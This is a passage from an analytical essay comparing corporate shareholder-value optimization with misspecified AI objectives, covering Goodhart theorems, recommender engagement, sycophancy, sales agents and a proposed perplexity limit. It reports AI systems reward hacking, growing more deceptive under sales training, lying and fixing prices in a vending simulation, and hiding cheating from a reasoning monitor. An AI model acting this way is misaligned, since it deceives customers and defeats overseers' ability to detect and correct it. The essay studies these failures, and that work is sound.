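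Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every good omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could still trade some of an omitted good for more of a good the objective includes. But if a law kept well-being from falling below 8, the program would stop at a watch time of 6, and the service would be better off than before. Friedman relied on laws to set such limits.

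Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can exceed any bound. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall very low. The first condition holds, for example, if each extra unit of a good adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the unit before.

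### Changing the proxy in time

People can avoid the loss by changing the objective as they go. The video service could ask the program for more watch time until watch time reached about 7.1, then stop the program. If the program had gone too far, the service could ask it for well-being instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people repeatedly choose the goods that currently add the most value for the resources they use, each round can leave them better off.

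This result holds only under the demanding conditions that the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop people from changing its objective. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. People must also be able to see the state of all the goods, including those the proxy omits.

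The corporate record fits parts of this model. The share price omits harm that a company never has to pay for, and DuPont gave its neighbours' health almost no weight. But raising the share price does not always reduce other goods. A company can become more valuable by cutting waste, such as an unneeded jet or a badly run division, without using up anything that others care about, and many American companies had such waste around 1980. Later, companies that appointed business graduates seem to have raised profits mainly by holding down pay. We would expect easy gains followed by transfers under the model, but these studies cover different companies and do not test it.

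Companies did not push the omitted goods to their minimum either. Labour's share of American business income fell, but it stayed far above the least that workers could survive on. Workers' ability to find other jobs limits what companies can do, as do laws on minimum wages and safety. The theorem describes the result of unlimited optimization, so it is a poor guide to how far a particular company will optimize.

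Backdated stock options became much rarer once executives had to report grants quickly, so changing the rules worked well in that case. It worked badly at DuPont because people could not see the good that the company was using up, and the company had influence over the rules meant to restrain it. This happened even though DuPont moved slowly enough for regulators to react, so slowness alone is not much protection.

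### When the largest errors win

A proxy can also fail because it contains errors, even if it leaves out nothing in principle. Suppose a company chooses among 1,000 investments whose true worth is spread evenly between zero and $10 million. Its forecasts are correct for 990 of them but overstate the other ten, which are no better or worse than the rest, by at least $100 million each.

If the company picks the 100 investments with the highest forecasts, it gets the ten mistakes and the 90 best of the others, and the 100 are worth about $9.1 million each on average. If it picks just the top ten, it gets only the mistakes, worth $5 million each on average, so being more selective leaves it no better off than choosing at random.

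El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They study what happens to G as one keeps only options with higher and higher values of M. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. The table gives four of their cases, in which the error is unrelated to the goal.

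| Error | Goal | What happens to the goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, so very large errors are extremely rare | Bell curve | It keeps rising, though the measure slowly becomes less informative |
| Exponential, so large errors are more common | Between 0 and 1 | It rises, then levels off |
| Power law, so very large errors are more common still | Between 0 and 1 | It rises, then falls back to its level under random choice |
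| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the error | It keeps rising, and the measure stays informative |

When a measure's errors have heavy tails, it may be safe only for mild selection, even if it correlates closely with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about half of the options can be counterproductive. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

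In the third case, too much optimization loses the earlier gains but leaves people no worse off than choosing at random would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that results on the goal can also become infinitely bad, but only in an example they built for the purpose, where worse options have errors with heavier tails.

A year later, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) looked more closely at errors that are related to the goal. If the goal and the error follow bell curves, this relation makes little difference as long as the goal varies more than the error. In another of the paper's examples, large errors tend to occur where there is little of the goal, so selecting for the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Each doubling of the required score cuts the average goal to a quarter in one version of this example, and to an eighth in another version where the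 error has a thinner tail. The thinner tail makes things worse because an extreme error is then a stronger sign that an option has almost none of the goal.

The share price may have errors of this kind. Executives have more reason to hide bad news than good news, so a price can be furthest above a company's value when the company is in the most trouble, as at Enron. A few deals also accounted for most of the losses to buyers' shareholders in acquisitions from 1998 to 2001, which suggests that the errors have a heavy tail. But the true values of companies vary enormously too, and the theorems' conclusions depend on whether the errors or the true values have the heavier tail. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures which is heavier for companies or AI.

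### More capable optimizers

The effect of an imperfect objective also depends on how capable the optimizer is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a system with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. It assumes that nearly all the outcomes the system could aim for would be bad for people, but that acting at random would leave the world roughly as it is. Under these assumptions, an incompetent system does little damage, but a highly capable one reaches whatever outcome scores best, which will probably be bad unless the objective contains a vast amount of information about what people want.

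They estimate how much information is needed by multiplying the information that identifies a single acceptable outcome by roughly the number of alternatives the system needs because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the system might need millions or billions of alternatives.

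The main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. People do not learn values this way, since someone who knows that a blackout is bad can work out that a longer one is worse. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalizing would not help enough, but they prove a version of the theorem only for a simple case, in which outcomes fall into known groups and nothing learned about one group applies to another. The result is therefore a warning about fixed objectives and very capable systems, and gives no probability of disaster.

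Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system with a flawed objective can improve on the status quo if its capabilities are limited by the right amount, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Companies may similarly do best under moderate pressure to raise the share price. Managers who ignored the share price wasted money on jets and conglomerates, while some whose shares were about to vest held back investment. No study has found the best amount of pressure. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether continually updating the objective would prevent the harm.

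According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in 2022 showed that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains how this can happen when a program trained to judge answers supplies the reward. Early in the agent's training, higher scores go with better answers. Stronger optimization leads to unusual answers, which the program may misjudge because it rarely saw similar ones in its own training.

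### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward that developers give an AI system to an employment contract. An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Rewards have similar gaps. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race.

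Human contracts work despite being incomplete because law and social norms fill many of the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward does not account for it. A human worker whose contract also omits the vase walks around it, expecting to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed if it breaks.

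A rule about vases would not solve the problem, because if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed, most people would want the worker to hurry even if the vase broke. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation and count that condemnation against those actions.

Companies have people who can make such predictions, but the method has still failed in some cases. Shleifer and Summers described unwritten promises to older workers, which held only as long as the people in charge felt bound by norms. A hostile bidder who did not feel bound could break them. DuPont's neighbours had no contract at all, and the law did little to protect them.

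Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Google as an artificial agent. They write that it cares about offensive labels on users' photos partly because its employees have ethics and partly because customers, advertisers and investors react. Like Jensen's enlightened value maximization, such reactions do little for people whose own reactions do not affect the company.

The comparison with the robot is less exact for language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every possible prompt and answer. But these models learn much about laws and norms from their training text, so they can fill some gaps in the contract that the robot could not.

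*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how a business objective affects this ability. Eight language models played an assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each read a report with a doubtful safety signal and a reassuring comment from a company expert. In one report, near-accidents were several times more frequent on the third shift than on the others, and a manager attributed this to that shift's good reporting habits. Some prompts made profitability the primary objective but also warned against both needless alarms and missed risks.

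Over 3,600 trials, the profit objective raised the share of answers that dismissed the concern by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models acknowledged the risk in over 99% of cases with or without the profit objective, but they more often gave financial reasons for setting the risk aside when they had that objective.

The objective did not override everything else the models had learned. Most answers still recommended telling the board, and every model raised the danger when it was obvious. Three of the eight models barely changed their judgments. All eight are older than today's leading models. The signals were also ambiguous, so an answer that dismissed one was not necessarily wrong.

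So blames the profit motive, but in a follow-up with four of the models, an objective of serving stakeholders raised dismissals by 6.4 points, close to the 8.3 points for profit. The stakeholder result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Only an objective devoted solely to safety had no effect. The models may become less cautious when given almost any general business purpose, in which case replacing shareholder value with a broader aim would not be enough.

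### The case for the analogy

In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs", artificial entities that pursue their own goals and that the people inside them do not fully control. In a book published that year, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly compared financial markets that optimize for shareholder value to an AI that has escaped human control.

Legal scholars make a more modest comparison. Tallarita wrote in 2023 that the alignment problem "is quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". Kolt (2025) cites this line in *Governing AI Agents*, which applies the law and economics of agency problems to AI. In both cases, someone delegates decisions to an agent that knows things they do not and may act against their wishes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds the question of whose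 wishes should count, much as Blair and Stout asked whom a board should serve. It examines whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

Stross's and O'Reilly's arguments require companies and markets to behave like minds, which is hard to show. The omitted-goods model assumes much less. It applies to anything that keeps choosing actions to raise a measure, when those actions use up something the measure leaves out. DuPont's decision to keep releasing C8 fits this description, and so does a program that maximizes watch time. We can infer little from this similarity about how severe the harm will be, because that depends on the optimizer and on what restrains it.

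### How AI systems differ from companies

A company acts through people, and some of them object. DuPont's medical and legal departments favoured giving up C8, and OpenAI's employees forced the return of their chief executive within days. Objections often fail, but a company that plans something harmful has to find people who will do it and keep quiet. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and if one copy will carry out a harmful task, the others probably will too. This makes AI more dangerous unless developers have successfully trained the model to refuse, in which case every copy is likely to refuse.

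AI systems also act much faster than corporations. DuPont had been using C8 for half a century before it faced large penalties, while a program can take thousands of actions before anyone reviews the first. This speed makes AI more dangerous because updating a proxy works only if people can react in time. Developers can retrain a model much faster than legislators can change corporate law, but they have to notice the problem first.

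A court can fine a company directly or order it to stop doing harm. An AI system owns nothing, so any fine falls on its developer or user. While those people control the system, the law can restrain it through them, much as it restrains a factory through its owner. If the system does things they don't expect and can't stop, fining them will do less good, which makes AI more dangerous. The effect of competition is harder to judge. Rivals give workers and customers somewhere else to go, but they also gain an advantage when a company spends money on protecting its neighbours. Competition could affect AI developers in both ways too.

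Companies also do not maximize consistently. Managers pursue perks and pet projects, and large companies state many goals. Jensen saw having many goals as a way for managers to escape blame, but it may also limit the damage, because a company with several aims is less likely to sacrifice everything else to one of them. An AI system trained hard on a single score could be more single-minded, and so more dangerous. Today's general-purpose models do not fit this description well, because developers train them in several stages with partly conflicting objectives.

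Investors outside the company set its share price, which is another safeguard. An investor who discovers that a company's profits are false can sell the shares, and the price falls. A program that scores an AI system's answers will keep rewarding answers that exploit its flaws unless the developers notice and change it. This makes AI more dangerous where cheating is hard to detect. But investors correct only mistakes about how much money a company will make, so the price still omits harm the company does to others. Developers can test an AI system before release, change the reward and train it again, whereas nobody can rerun a company's history with a different objective. This makes AI safer if developers take the time to do it.

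Finally, a trained system may not pursue the objective its developers used to train it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons: a model of limited size may be unable to represent the best solution, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. For example, a program that learned to recognize insects from photographs with leaves in the background may miss an insect on a different background.

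Executives do not exactly pursue shareholder value either, and agency theory began with this problem. But boards know roughly what executives want, such as money and a secure position, and can offer it on conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system has no such interests of its own at the start, because its designers supply the goal. This should make AI safer, but developers cannot yet tell what goal a system has learned by inspecting it. A model trained on people's ratings might learn to be helpful, just as a child paid for each book might come to love reading. The model might also learn a goal that nobody intended, and then correcting the reward might not correct the model. This difference from executives makes AI harder to predict, and could make it either safer or more dangerous.

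Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimization will plausibly become harmful by default in general-purpose AI, and that developers should therefore limit it. The evidence for this default is thin, because it depends on the tails of errors that nobody has measured. The theorems are also harder to apply to their case, because the proofs cover what happens when something succeeds in pushing the proxy very high, while Maier and colleagues stress that training falls short of its objective. They argue more convincingly that nobody can know in advance at what point optimization becomes harmful, because that would require an exact description of human goals, which developers lack.

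## Which AI objectives could become entrenched

Shareholder value has lasted partly because executive pay, disclosure rules and management training developed around it. Some AI objectives could become hard to replace in the same way. This argument from corporations to AI has four premises.

1. Developers adopt a proxy objective because they can measure it.
2. They build rewards, evaluations and decisions about which systems to release around that measure.
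3. Switching to another measure becomes costly for the people who would have to agree to it.
4. The optimizers grow stronger, so pursuing the same measure does more harm.

If all four hold, an objective that was fairly harmless when developers chose it could become dangerous at a time when it is hard to change.

The first two describe most AI development, because training requires a score. How hard it is to switch is much less certain and differs a lot between objectives. The optimizers are also getting stronger, which has no close parallel in the corporate case, because executives in 2000 had stronger incentives than executives in 1980 but were no cleverer. Stronger AI systems won't necessarily do more harm, since they may also understand better what people want and fill gaps in their instructions that a weaker system would miss.

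### Engagement on social media

Recommender systems choose which posts or videos to show each user. Platforms usually train them to predict engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Platforms record engagement automatically, but they have to ask users whether they were glad to have seen a post.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares the posts that Twitter's engagement algorithm picked for about 800 users in February 2023 with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The users were shown both sets and asked about them. Of the political posts that the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in chronological order. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer those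 posts to the chronological ones. They did slightly prefer the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was a passable proxy for users' preferences except on political posts.

The researchers also ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted to see. This ranking reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. What users say they want is also a proxy, and a platform that ranked posts by it would need to look for different problems.

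Engagement has nearly every feature that makes an objective hard to replace. Advertisers pay for attention, so a platform that holds less of it has less to sell. People who make videos for a living have learned which videos the algorithm promotes. Investors compare platforms by how many people use them each day. If only one platform changed its objective, it would probably lose some of its users' time to a competitor.

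In 2012 YouTube changed its main measure from the number of views to the time people spent watching. Cristos Goodrow, who ran its search and recommendation engineering, recalled that views fell by about 20% almost at once, but the company kept the new measure. So a large platform can abandon a closely followed measure. But viewing time was also a form of engagement, and more of it meant more advertising, so the example is weaker evidence that a platform would adopt a measure that made people watch less.

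### Ratings from users

Chatbot companies can ask for opinions more easily because people are already typing to the product. ChatGPT lets users rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas, which researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on these ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on the usual tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it.

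Ratings also determine how companies compare with one another. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

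If 27 versions are equally good, but each score contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage from picking the best is genuine. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way to find out which version people prefer. The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which could help them train for the kind of question its visitors ask.

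Leaderboards seem easier to replace than engagement. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, companies advertised their models for years with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Companies have stopped reporting the results, which they could do without anyone's permission.

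However, companies presumably dropped MMLU because scores had stopped improving. A company, especially one near the top, has no such reason to abandon a ranking that rewards flattery but still separates the leaders from the rest.

### Agents with something to sell

A business that uses an AI agent to sell things already has an objective to give the agent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models on customers' choices. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions. Another model played 20 customers, who chose between pairs of pitches. One training method used the pitches that most customers preferred, and a second also taught the models to predict the customers' comments.

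| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained version | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on choices | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, trained on choices and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on choices | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

The study's best-known result, a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point advantage came with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while the 14.0% rise came with a 5.9-point advantage. The "sales" figure is the margin above an even split of the contests, not a measure of revenue. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

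Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate without selling noticeably more. But if it wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the number of misleading pitches rose from about nine to 15 or fewer, and chance could explain some of that increase. The results for social media posts were larger but less consistent. Under the second method, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in Llama's, although both models became more popular with their audience. So competing for approval often, but not always, made the models less honest, even when their instructions told them to be truthful.

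Training made Llama's pitches more persuasive. El and Zou showed people pitches the model wrote before and after training, and people preferred the later ones in 520 of 925 cases.

An agent can also behave badly because of its instructions alone. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, reported a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine for a year. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It made more money than earlier models had, but it also promised a customer a refund that it never paid, lied to suppliers and arranged with competitors to fix prices. The wording of the instruction encouraged this, and the model showed signs of detecting that the business was not real, so the test is weak evidence about how it would treat actual customers. The trials by So are better evidence, because a much milder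 profit objective still had some effect in them.

The owner of an AI sales agent can rewrite its instructions in a minute. But the owner is usually a company that investors judge by its profit, and the manager who wrote the instructions may earn a bonus for sales. With these incentives, the agent's objective is as hard to change as the company's. Customers bear much of the harm from a misleading pitch, and as El and Zou observe, a company may have to answer for that harm only if a court finds it liable.

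### Perplexity as a limit

A measure that a whole industry shares could be harder to replace than one company's. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

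Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word). Suppose a passage has four words, and the model had given the words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is

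perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A lower figure is better. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that developers' many techniques mostly draw on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. The essay gives the loss of OpenAI's models on one dataset, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026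 than from 2022 through 2025. This supports the premise that the optimizers are growing stronger.

A limit on perplexity is meant to hold back dangerous abilities until people can monitor them. A company that has reached the limit would want the most capable model it can build without crossing it, so it gains if the model's perplexity makes it look less capable than it is.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to show this. The capability score combines many tests into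 one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't reliably rule that out.

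The second drawback is that companies could game the limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes the concern that a developer could easily change its training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that could never write the letter Z might still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect subtler ones, as well as cases where nobody can say whether a new training method counts as gaming.

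Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. The companies would be responding to a partial measure, much as Holmström and Milgrom's manager did by stopping product development once the company paid only for sales.

Pachocki's essay anticipated some of this. It proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and it names advances outside pretraining as one of the difficulties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among reasoning models anyone can download, those built on base models of equal perplexity still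 improved about half as fast as the best ones. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts this assumption, since companies under a limit would put more effort into everything else.

Half the speed would still be a considerable slowdown, and Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal on balance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit and use them all at once when it ended.

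Nobody has adopted the limit yet, and the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be set, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. If companies adopted it, they might find it difficult to replace. A common measure becomes more useful as more companies report it, as with the technologies in Arthur's model. Companies would move researchers and computers into reinforcement learning, and those that did best at it would have reason to oppose a tighter limit. The limit might also continue to reassure governments after it had stopped restraining anything.

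### Changing a model and changing a measure

The best reason to doubt that AI objectives will become entrenched is that developers have changed them quickly. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. It had kept the previous version and could restore it, whereas a company that has closed a factory and dismissed its staff cannot go back.

But OpenAI changed only one model. It still had reasons to care what users thought, because people who like a chatbot keep paying for it. The table separates changes to a model from changes to a company's incentives.

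| Objective | Changing one system | Changing how people judge success |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The platform adjusts its ranking | Advertisers and investors have to accept another measure of a platform's worth |
| User ratings | The developer restores an earlier model or retrains it | Customers need another way to choose a chatbot |
| Sales | The owner rewrites the agent's instructions | The company has to stop judging its managers by profit |
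| A perplexity limit | The company trains its next model differently | All the companies in the agreement have to consent |

Corporations show the same difference, since a board can rewrite its own bonus plan but not what analysts forecast.

Even a single model can be hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment delayed the change by about six months, which is very short compared with the history of shareholder value. The evidence so far suggests that developers can correct a model's behaviour quickly once they notice a problem and want to fix it, though there is less evidence that they would do so when the problem makes money.

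### Keeping a measure replaceable

One remedy is to schedule revisions of an objective in advance. The model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell implies that changing a proxy in time can prevent much of the harm, and Larsen and colleagues count on companies to amend a perplexity limit repeatedly as they find its faults. Regulators do not always revise their measures, however. The SEC, for example, has kept its comparison of shareholder returns through several rewrites of its rules.

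If a limit expired unless the companies renewed it, those who wanted to keep it would have to get it renewed. This is dangerous for a safety rule, because a company that disliked the limit could refuse to renew it and end up with none. An annual review could also come too late, because at the pace Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI's loss falls as far in about seven weeks as it used to fall in a year. It might work better to require a review whenever models with the same loss differ in capability by more than a set amount.

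Using several measures would address some of the omissions. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that the share of the work AI does and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

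Jensen's complaint about multiple objectives applies less to limits, because an agreement can require a company to stay within all of them. If a maximum capability score of 140 had been added to the rule on loss, o3 would have failed. In training, however, a developer has to weigh the measures against each other, and an extra one can make things worse, as when the ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training weakened a better measure.

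Developers can also keep a measure out of training. OpenAI calculated its loss figures on code it had held back from its own codebase, so the models could not score well by memorizing it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence for this remedy. Models working on programming tasks sometimes cheated, and often wrote in their reasoning that they would. A second model that read the reasoning caught much of the cheating. When the researchers also penalized the first model for such thoughts, it eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it, so its reasoning was no longer a good measure of whether it was cheating.

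Holding data back does not stop developers from choosing the version that scores best, as Meta could with its 27 versions. It also would not help with the missing Z, because the developer in that case wants a bad score. A measure stays reliable longer if developers rarely look at it and little depends on it, but a capability limit is useful only if a great deal depends on it.

That leaves the question of who does the measuring. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. At present, outsiders can see a good deal but can't always report it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one such case in its *Independent Assessment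 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal, but readers still have to take its judgment largely on trust.

An outside judge may also depend on the company it is judging. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was formally independent, but in 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Chatbot Arena began as an academic project and became a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may have a reason to be lenient, because it may need the developer's permission to do future evaluations. A legal right of access would remove that reason.
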